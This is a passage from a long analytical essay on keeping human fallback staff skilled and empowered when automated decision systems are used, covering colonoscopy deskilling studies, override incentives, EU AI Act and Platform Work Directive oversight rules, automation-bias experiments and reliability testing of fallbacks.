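The best-known evidence on AI and skill decay is a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan discuss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres where doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

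This made it possible to compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using it. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In roughly the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

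Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The drop was larger among the five women, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The rate also fell most at the centres that had found the most adenomas before. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, since a group with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever happens in between.

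The study didn't show that doctors missed more of the dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

### What else could explain the drop

The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could have distorted their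 result. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

They could do more to account for differences between the patients. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate. Another of their figures gives a reason to doubt that AI alone caused the decline. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they did use AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. This second difference could be chance, but a heavier workload would lower both rates, whereas lost skill should mainly affect the examinations without AI.

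The Polish team interpret this figure differently, arguing that AI looks helpful in some randomised trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. The data fit either explanation, so only a trial that controls the workload could decide between them.

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may have changed their habits instead. Two of the Polish researchers told GI & Hepatology News that a drop in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". This is compatible with Osmani's doubt, since behaviour can change without any loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which readers of breast scans found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

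To work as a fallback, doctors who have stopped searching carefully might need only a reminder that the AI is off that day, but those who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma need practice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is reasonable in principle, but the low detection rate with AI gives no sign that these doctors used the freed attention well. In their reply to this and other letters,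 the Polish researchers said their study could generate hypotheses but not settle them, and asked for proper trials.

### Later studies found no decline

Two larger studies have since suggested the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas became better, and the others stayed about the same.

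*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called this reassuring but noted that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also attributed the Polish drop especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right because the Polish study included none.

A Norwegian trial is more informative because it also tested doctors after taking the AI away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. By the end, the doctors were about as good at finding growths as they had been at the start, although the researchers had expected them to find more with AI and to keep the improvement afterwards.

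| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 | 53 | 13 |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half with AI | 5,013 in three phases |
| Period | About six months | Three years | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Result without AI, after doctors had used it | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

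The Norwegian result rules out a drop as large as the central Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Its confidence interval allows for a fall in detection from 29.7% to about 26%. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in people's ability to spot smaller ones. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the conflicting results did not come from rival groups of researchers.

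*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing. The Japanese and Norwegian results, which the review doesn't include, weaken that signal further. On present evidence, experienced doctors who use this kind of AI for some months probably don't lose much skill.

That is less reassuring for a benefits office, because these doctors performed colonoscopies throughout, and the AI only marked spots on a screen they were already watching. MiDAS decided whole fraud cases on its own. A caseworker who handles no such cases for a year is more like the people in Arthur's meta-analysis than like the doctors in Bergen.

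### Skill that staff never had

A refresher course is meant for staff who once knew how to do the job. Suppose 15% of an office's staff leave each year and newcomers replace them. Five years after the job is automated, only 44% of the staff will have worked there before the change. The others will never have done the job, and a two-day refresher won't teach it to them.

The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about this group. The Polish study included only veteran doctors, the Japanese one excluded examinations by novices, and even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. With AI, those Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% without it. After the AI was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better than before they had used it, so they had not learned from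 it to find more polyps on their own.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, worry about trainees who use AI from the start. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was helping. A trainee who learns to wait for the AI's markings may never learn to search the image unaided. This is plausible but untested in true beginners.

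In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had worked by hand. The AI group had finished slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it, but it covered only a single session, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare after a year on the job.

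A deployer should keep a record of who has done the work unaided, how often and how recently. Job titles won't show this, because a senior caseworker hired after the system was introduced may have worked for ten years without ever deciding a case alone.

### Work by hand on a schedule

The most obvious remedy is to switch the automation off for part of the working week. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling time for doctors to practise without AI, in routine work or in simulation, and separately checking how they perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees.

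In the months after the AI arrived, doctors at the Polish centres still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the drop in their performance, even that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of aided and unaided work, and their performance didn't decline. Neither study compared different amounts of manual work, so the right share is unknown.

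Part of the burden of unaided practice falls on the public, who get a person's decision when the automation might have made a better one. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors in such a clinic did one examination in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in between one and two more of every 100 patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies found a benefit regardless of the doctor's skill. In the Norwegian trial, however, AI made no measurable difference to experienced doctors, so an occasional day without it would have done their patients little harm.

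An office can often avoid this drawback by having the caseworker decide before seeing the software's answer. If the two disagree, someone reviews the case before the decision goes out. The claimant still benefits from the software, and the caseworker gets practice and immediate feedback. The only drawback for the office is the time required. At ten minutes each, 50 such cases a week take a little over eight hours. This also keeps staff engaged in the way Casner's team thought necessary, although their experiment didn't test it as a remedy.

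### Rotation

Rotation spreads manual work over time as well as between people. Suppose 16 employees take turns in pairs, with each pair spending one week at a desk that handles cases without the software. Everyone then goes at most seven weeks without practice. If the office instead gave each person all their manual cases in a single block every January, they would handle the same number of cases but go most of the year without practice.

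Each change of shift reduces output. If people work at half speed on the first day of a five-day turn, the desk loses a tenth of its output. Longer turns reduce that loss but lengthen the gap before each person's next turn. Because people lose more skill over longer gaps, an office with many people and little manual work may do better to rotate a smaller group more often.

### Simulators and refreshers

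A simulator can give staff more practice in rare emergencies than real cases can. In their review of earlier work, Arthur and colleagues say that a training device's appearance may matter much less than whether the trainee has to do what the real job requires. They also found that skills decayed less when the later test conditions resembled those of the training. A benefits office could build an adequate simulator from old case files with the software's conclusions removed, as long as staff work with the same time limits and records they would have during an outage.

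Another advantage of old files is that someone already knows the right answer. In live work, a caseworker may never hear that a decision was wrong, and researchers have linked poor feedback to greater loss of skill. But simulated work takes time away from real cases. If 20 people spend two hours a month on it, the office loses 480 hours of casework a year, about as much as one employee does in 17 weeks.

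An office can set the interval between refreshers by testing its own people. It could give some of them a set of old cases one month after their last manual work, others after three months and others after six, then schedule refreshers before the average score becomes unacceptable. Fixed procedures and diagnosis may need different intervals. A written checklist can replace much of the practice needed for a fixed procedure, which leaves more time for practising judgement.

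Longer initial training lets an office wait longer between refreshers. Arthur and colleagues describe a study of soldiers who learned to take apart and reassemble a machine gun. The more they practised after they could already do it, the less they later forgot. The office pays for the extra training at the start, and loses that investment if the employee leaves.

Mental rehearsal, in which people go through a task in their heads, is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. An earlier meta-analysis that Arthur and colleagues cite found that it worked for physical tasks and worked better for mental ones. A team could spend 15 minutes a week talking through a case as if the software were down. This gets people to recall the steps, though it won't reveal problems such as an expired password.

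### Routine cases for newcomers

New staff need to start with easy cases, but software usually takes those. If they see only the cases left for people, they have to learn from the hardest work. The deployer can instead withhold some routine cases from the automation and give them to new staff, who work without its answers.

Suppose each newcomer decides 400 routine cases in the first year. An experienced caseworker needs five minutes for such a case, but a newcomer needs 15, and a colleague spends another five checking the result. The 400 cases then take 133 hours of staff time, or nearly five weeks at 28 hours a week. The software would have handled them at almost no cost. An office that hires three people a year would use about a quarter of one employee's working time this way.

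No colonoscopy study tested such an apprenticeship, and the 400 is an invented number. The main argument for the apprenticeship is that the alternatives are worse, since lectures don't give newcomers practice and an outage is a bad time to decide a first case. The office can avoid making the apprenticeship longer than necessary by ending it when a newcomer reaches a set standard, rather than after a fixed number of cases.

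### How many people to keep in practice

Manual cases are scarce once the automation works well, so a deployer has to choose between giving many people a little practice and giving a few people enough. Suppose an agency has 1,200 manual cases a year and a reserve of 20 people who mostly do other jobs. Each person needs 100 cases a year to stay in practice. Sharing the cases equally would give each person only 60, so nobody would get enough practice. The agency could instead keep 12 people in practice by giving them 100 cases each.

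Suppose someone in practice decides six cases an hour and gets 5% wrong. Someone who handles 60 cases a year decides four an hour and gets 20% wrong, and someone who handles none decides three an hour and gets 30% wrong. The table shows what each arrangement can do in an hour when the automation fails.

| Arrangement | Cases decided | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people with 60 cases a year each | 80 | 64 | 16 |
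| 12 people with 100 cases each | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| The same 12, plus eight people without practice | 96 | 85 | 11 |
| 20 people with 100 cases each | 120 | 114 | 6 |

The team of 12 gets more cases right than the team of 20 and makes about a quarter as many mistakes. If every wrong decision led to a three-hour appeal, an hour of work by the larger team would create 48 hours of appeals, compared with 11 for the smaller team. But the smaller team decides fewer cases in total, so its queue grows faster.

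Its advantage depends on how much skill the others have lost. The smaller team gets more cases right per hour if

$$r < \frac{M}{mN}$$

where M is the number of manual cases a year, m is the minimum each person needs, N is the size of the larger team, and r is the number of correct decisions an under-practised person makes for each one that a practised person makes. Here M/(mN) is 1,200/2,000, or 0.6. An under-practised person gets 3.2 cases an hour right and a practised one 5.7, so r is 0.56 and the smaller team wins. If people with 60 cases a year could still decide five an hour with 10% wrong, r would be 0.79 and the team of 20 would be better.

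Dismissing the other eight people would be a mistake in either case. Even without practice, they add 17 correct decisions an hour, and they would do better if they got only the simplest cases. The best arrangement, however, is to bring all 20 people up to the minimum by withholding 800 more cases a year from the software. At ten minutes each, those cases take 133 hours a year. The agency can then decide 120 cases an hour in an outage, instead of 72 with the team of 12.

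Those 800 claimants bear some risk. If the software gets 1% of such cases wrong and practised staff get 5% wrong, the agency makes about 32 more mistakes a year by having staff decide them, unless it checks each decision against the software's answer before sending it out.

A real minimum is harder to set than this example suggests. Competence doesn't suddenly disappear below a certain number of cases, so the agency has to decide what error rate it can accept and then find how many cases keep people below it. One person's results won't help much, because someone who decides 60 cases a year with a 5% error rate makes three mistakes on average but could easily make one or six by luck. Budzyń and colleagues had the same problem and warned against reading much into any one doctor's figures. The agency would have to pool results from everyone with a similar amount of practice.

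Even handling 100 cases a year each won't keep people familiar with every kind of case. Each of the 12 people would see a kind that makes up one in 500 cases only about once every five years, so the agency would have to teach it from old files.

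## Authority, information and working conditions for fallback staff

A caseworker who has kept in practice may still be unable or reluctant to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose she sees within ten minutes of opening a file that the software was wrong to flag the claimant for fraud. Her account may let her add a comment but not remove the flag. If she can remove it, she may not have access to the payslips that would prove her right, or time to read them because 40 more files are due that day. She may also hesitate because the last colleague who removed a flag had to defend it to a manager.

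### Fear of overriding

A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. The White House reports that her doctors were afraid to override the system, but does not say why. One likely reason is that a doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller despite a warning may be held responsible for any harm, but can cite the warning to justify refusing.

A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the system is wrong. If she overrides it and turns out to be mistaken, she gets a reprimand, which she minds 20 times as much as having agreed with a wrong decision. Overriding then costs her 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, and agreeing costs her 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If she thinks only of herself, she agrees with a decision that she believes is wrong. In general, such a reviewer overrides the system only if

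$$p > \frac{B}{B+b}$$

where p is her probability that the system is wrong, B is what a mistaken override costs her, and b is what a mistaken agreement costs her. With a B of 20 and a b of 1, she has to be more than 95% sure.

Reviewers can be discouraged from overriding the system without the threat of punishment. If an override takes a 20-minute form and a supervisor's signature while agreement takes one click, a reviewer with a full queue has much the same incentive to agree as one who fears punishment. A manager can lower how confident reviewers need to be that the system is wrong before they override it, either by making overrides easier or by also asking for reasons in a sample of agreements. If wrong overrides and wrong agreements have equal consequences for the reviewer, that threshold falls to 50%. Ideally it would depend on the harm to the claimant and the public, not on the reviewer's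 own position.

### One overruled decision, followed to its end

In a hypothetical case, software flags a claimant for fraud. The agency stops her $300 weekly benefit for ten weeks, takes a $900 tax refund and adds a $2,000 penalty, of which she has paid $400. She appeals, and a reviewer finds that the software had spread her wages for a quarter over weeks in which she didn't work.

After finding a mistake, the reviewer has to change the decision. This step fails if she can only ask the unit that made the mistake to correct it, or if her correction has to wait three weeks for a supervisor's approval. In Michigan, the head of the unit that collected overpayments said she had no power to stop collection.

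Next, the change has to reach every connected system. The claims system holds the original flag, but the payment system, the collection unit and the tax office may each hold a copy. A connection that sends out new debts every night may have no way to cancel one. If four systems need the correction and each update works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are corrected in only 81% of cases. Because the wage records that triggered the flag haven't changed, the software may also raise it again on its next run and overwrite the reviewer's decision. To prevent this, the agency has to store the override as a separate record that the software can't replace without new evidence.

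The agency then has to undo the consequences. It owes the claimant $3,000 in benefits, the $900 refund and the $400 she paid toward the penalty, or $4,300 in all, and it has to cancel the remaining $1,600 of the penalty. Three departments may hold the money, and removing the flag will not necessarily make any of them pay. Some of the harm is outside the agency's systems, such as a late fee on her rent or a mark on her credit record, but the agency can at least write to the landlord and the lender to confirm that it made the mistake.

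The hospital patient would have needed the same follow-through. If a doctor had given her the medicine, her pain would have ended that night, but the dog's prescriptions would have stayed in her record and the next doctor would have seen the same warning.

Finally, somebody has to fix whatever is causing the errors. Suppose the averaging rule has led to wrong decisions for 400 people, and one in ten appeals. Ten reviewers correct four cases each, and none of them sees enough cases to notice a pattern. The other 360 people keep their wrong decisions. To reveal the pattern, each reviewer has to record why the decision was wrong, and somebody has to count the reasons every week. That person also needs the power to have the rule changed and the other 360 files reopened. A way to report problems isn't enough by itself. At the Michigan agency, a policy lawyer recommended against the fraud logic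 to no effect.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist that includes several of these steps. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers whether an organisation has escalation procedures, logs, an appeal mechanism and root-cause analysis after failures, and whether operators have the authority to override or disregard the system's output. An organisation could have all of these and still leave the claimant unpaid if it closes her case on the day the reviewer signs, so it should keep the case open until the money arrives.

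### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, divides responsibility for oversight between the provider that builds a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits, credit and job applications.

Article 14 deals mostly with design. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

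- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt if this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

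The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

The article doesn't define "support", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer with one well-trained overseer for 10,000 decisions a day might claim to comply, but article 14 would count against that claim because it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks. If the system is suspended, somebody still has to do the work, which is also a problem with the US order to discontinue non-compliant AI.

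These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act covers systems already in service on those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency that installs a system in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the oversight duties take effect, and a bank could run one indefinitely without them if it never changed the design significantly.

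The July amendment did not change the wording of articles 14 and 26, but it softened a more general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now support "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in article 14, for products covered by other EU laws that give at least as much protection.

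### Protection for staff who disagree

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who find work through digital platforms such as delivery and taxi apps. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override a decision. The article also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing this work, which lowers B in the formula.

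At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual automated decisions have affected workers, and workers' representatives must take part. If the evaluation shows that decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

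Article 11 adds the fallback by letting a worker ask for an explanation, talk to a contact person and request a review. The platform must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if it can't, offer adequate compensation. Like oversight staff, the contact person must have competence, training and authority, but the article doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. If a platform gives the two roles to different people, the contact person could therefore have less job security than the oversight staff.

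A platform must answer a request for review within two weeks of receiving it, but must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of adopting that decision. Read literally, these deadlines can require a correction before the answer is due. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the answer by 24 March.

| | AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, articles 10 and 11 |
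| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of staff | No figure | "Sufficient", no figure |
| Power to override | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for staff who override | None in these articles | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| Putting the outcome right | Not in these articles | Correction within two weeks, or compensation |
| Preventing a repeat | Suspend a system that presents a risk | Change the system or stop using it, if appropriate |
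| Start | December 2027 at the earliest | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most countries are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft law. The Czech Republic has a draft, and its main provisions are expected to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

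The European Commission can take countries that missed the deadline to court, but that is slow. In the meantime, a reviewer in most of the EU who overrides a platform's software has to rely on ordinary employment law. The four countries that met the deadline each have a law, but the count doesn't measure how well those laws protect reviewers.

### Whether reviewers correct errors

The EU's rules assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They often override good advice and follow bad advice. Explanations don't reliably help them tell the difference, and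 training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

Green's second criticism is that such policies can do harm. An agency can introduce a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that a person checks every decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

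Recent experiments mostly support his doubts about training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received normal advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

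This gap probably overstates the damage from misplaced trust. In the three altered cases, one group had bad advice while the other had help, so part of the gap comes from the first group's lack of help. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

Professional experience wasn't enough to prevent discrimination in a larger experiment on hiring and lending either. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) gave AI recommendations to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Follow-up interviews suggested that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override. Someone who sees one application at a time can hardly detect a bias that shows up only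 across hundreds, so an agency needs statistics more than vigilant reviewers to catch this kind of error.

The evidence on explanations is also discouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. The EDPS (2025) also disputes the common assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight.

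An explanation can be clear but based on incorrect information, such as Michigan's averaged wages, an error that only a payslip would have revealed.

### What a heavy workload does

Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and a reviewer works seven hours a day. She can check 28 cases properly. If her quota is 60, she can meet it by checking about 26 properly and approving the other 34 after a minute each, and her manager will see 60 reviewed cases.

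A reviewer may not notice that her standards have slipped. If 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, she can approve everything and still be right 98% of the time.

Requiring extra work for each correction has a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions while labelling data. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying them for good performance had no consistent effect, but those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. A caseworker deciding someone's benefits may care more about the result than these participants did. Still, a deployer that makes its reviewers write a page for each override and nothing for each approval creates similar conditions, and the errors they miss affect the public.

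### When oversight can work

Green's article includes a counter-example from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides seeing the score, staff had heard the caller's report and could look up the family's records.

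In the pooled experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore has to be better than the system at something, such as questioning an employer or noticing that a record belongs to someone else.

This makes human review of contested decisions more promising than routine approval. The reviewer has a reason to look closely, because the claimant brings new facts, such as a payslip, and errors are more common among contested decisions than among all decisions, unless people appeal at random. When staff at Michigan's agency rechecked the computer's fraud findings, they reversed most of them. That was after a public scandal, when managers wanted the errors found, so the case shows what reviewers can do with the organisation's support and is weaker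 evidence of how they perform in ordinary conditions.

The EDPS sets out conditions for effective oversight in the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In the summary by the law firm in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), operators need the power to intervene "without fear of repercussions", the information necessary to evaluate a decision, a clear interface, and suitable intentions and expertise. The experiments suggest some additions. Oversight is most likely to work if:

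- the reviewer can get evidence that the system didn't use, or can check the evidence it did use
- the error is visible in a single case (otherwise somebody has to compare many cases)
- a proper check fits into the time available
- overriding takes about as much effort as agreeing and carries no greater personal risk
- the reviewer learns later which decisions were right

The last condition rests mainly on what psychologists know about feedback and skill, not on experiments with fallback staff. I'm also wary of treating the list as a recipe, because no experiment has tested all the conditions together.

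### Support for the people who do the work

Staff need access to case records to decide cases when the main system is down. An agency can make a read-only copy of its open cases every night and keep it on separate equipment with separate logins. The copy needs only the information staff need to decide a case, such as the claimant's identity, contact details, last payment and recent wage records. It creates a privacy risk, so the agency should encrypt it, limit who can open it and delete each version when the next one arrives.

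Paper forms let staff record decisions until the system returns. Each form needs a unique number and the time of the decision. Otherwise someone may enter the same payment twice, or the restored system may overwrite a newer decision with an older one. Re-entering 300 forms at four minutes each takes 20 hours, and the agency has to include that time in its recovery plan.

A contact list should name the people who can restart the system, stop payments or collection, and reach the supplier, with a deputy for each. Staff need a copy stored outside the system in case it fails. The list should also say when to call, since NATS could reach the manufacturer of its flight-planning software but called it late.

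The agency can set quotas by timing a sample of careful reviews. If the average is 15 minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else for seven hours can complete at most 28 a day. A realistic quota is lower because people need breaks and some files are incomplete. Hard cases should count for more than easy ones, because under a flat quota a reviewer who takes on a complicated file falls behind a colleague who avoids it.

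Automation can also concentrate distressing work. Suppose 20 caseworkers handle 1,000 cases a week, and 20 of those cases involve violence or abuse, so each caseworker sees about one. If software takes 900 routine cases and two people handle the rest, each sees ten distressing cases a week, a fifth of their caseload. The agency can share these cases among more staff, schedule ordinary work after them, and let staff pass one on without giving a reason. It can also blur images until the reviewer needs the detail. Counselling helps only if staff can attend during paid hours without missing their quota.

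All these arrangements need a named manager, because otherwise each one belongs to a different department. The technology team may keep the offline copy, the appeals office the forms, and personnel the counselling contract, while nobody checks whether a caseworker could use them together. The manager needs a deputy, a budget and enough authority to pause collection or stop the software from issuing the kinds of decisions that reviewers keep reversing. If the manager needs permission from the department that runs the software, the reviewers are in no better position than the head of collections in Michigan.

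## Testing and measuring the fallback

An agency can have a named manager, an offline copy of its open cases and a stock of paper forms, and still not know whether the fallback will work in an outage. When a process that staff use every day breaks, someone complains within the hour. But if the password to the offline copy expires in March, nobody has a reason to notice until an outage in November. A test in April would reveal the problem seven months earlier.

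### How long a fault stays hidden

Engineers who look after emergency equipment have the same problem. A shutdown valve may stand open for years and then have to close once, and while it is open it is almost impossible to tell whether it has stuck. They therefore test the valve at fixed intervals and estimate the average chance that it will fail when somebody needs it:

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

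Here λ is the number of faults per year and τ is the number of years between tests. We divide by two because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests and then stays until the next one. P is both the chance that the equipment won't respond when somebody needs it and the share of the time that it is out of order, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

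The short formula is accurate only if faults are rare compared with tests. The exact version is

$$P = 1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda\tau}$$

Suppose a fallback develops one disabling fault every two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year. With a test once a year, the fallback is out of order 25% of the time by the short formula and 21% (about 11 weeks a year) by the exact one. With a test every quarter, the exact figure is 6%, or about three weeks a year. If nobody tests the fallback, there is a 92% chance that it will have stopped working within five years.

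One fault every two years is plausible because a fallback has many parts. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of a component that would fail about once in 56 years. An installation with 25 of them can expect to find a failure about every second year. An office's fallback could easily depend on 25 logins, phone numbers, forms and contacts.

### Tests that find only some of the faults

The formula assumes a perfect test, which finds every fault and introduces no new ones. In Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a test has a coverage c, the share of faults that it can find. The others stay hidden until there is an emergency or a complete overhaul, so the formula needs a separate term for them:

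$$P \approx \frac{c\lambda\tau}{2}+\frac{(1-c)\lambda T}{2}$$

T is the number of years between overhauls. For a human fallback, the closest equivalent to an overhaul is a rehearsal in which staff do the whole job without the software.

The table uses the exact version of this formula and the same rate of one fault every two years. The partial test, which finds 60% of faults, might be a phone call that shows whether the line works and somebody answers, but not whether that person can issue a payment by hand.

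| Testing plan | Average chance that the fallback fails |
| --- | --- |
| Full rehearsal every year | 21% |
| Full rehearsal every quarter | 6% |
| Partial test every quarter, full rehearsal every two years | 21% |
| Partial test every quarter, full rehearsal every five years | 39% |
| Partial test every month, full rehearsal every five years | 38% |

Tripling the number of phone calls barely changes the result, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from faults that phone calls can't detect.

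Plant operators also use a partial test, moving a valve by perhaps 15% of its travel to check whether it is stuck without stopping production. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that an operator can add this test to the existing schedule of full tests to improve safety, or run full tests less often and save money at the same level of risk. A manager with a good record of test calls will be similarly tempted to postpone the rehearsal.

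### Where people differ from valves

The formula treats a part as either working or broken, but skill fades gradually, and an office at half capacity still helps some people. An agency therefore has to decide what counts as failure, for example fewer than 60 correct decisions an hour.

Office faults also tend to come in groups, whereas the formula assumes a steady rate. A reorganisation can change 20 phone numbers in one weekend. The formula also assumes that the emergency is unrelated to the faults, but a cyberattack that stops the claims system may lock the offline copy as well. In that case, the fallback is more likely to fail in the emergency than on an average day.

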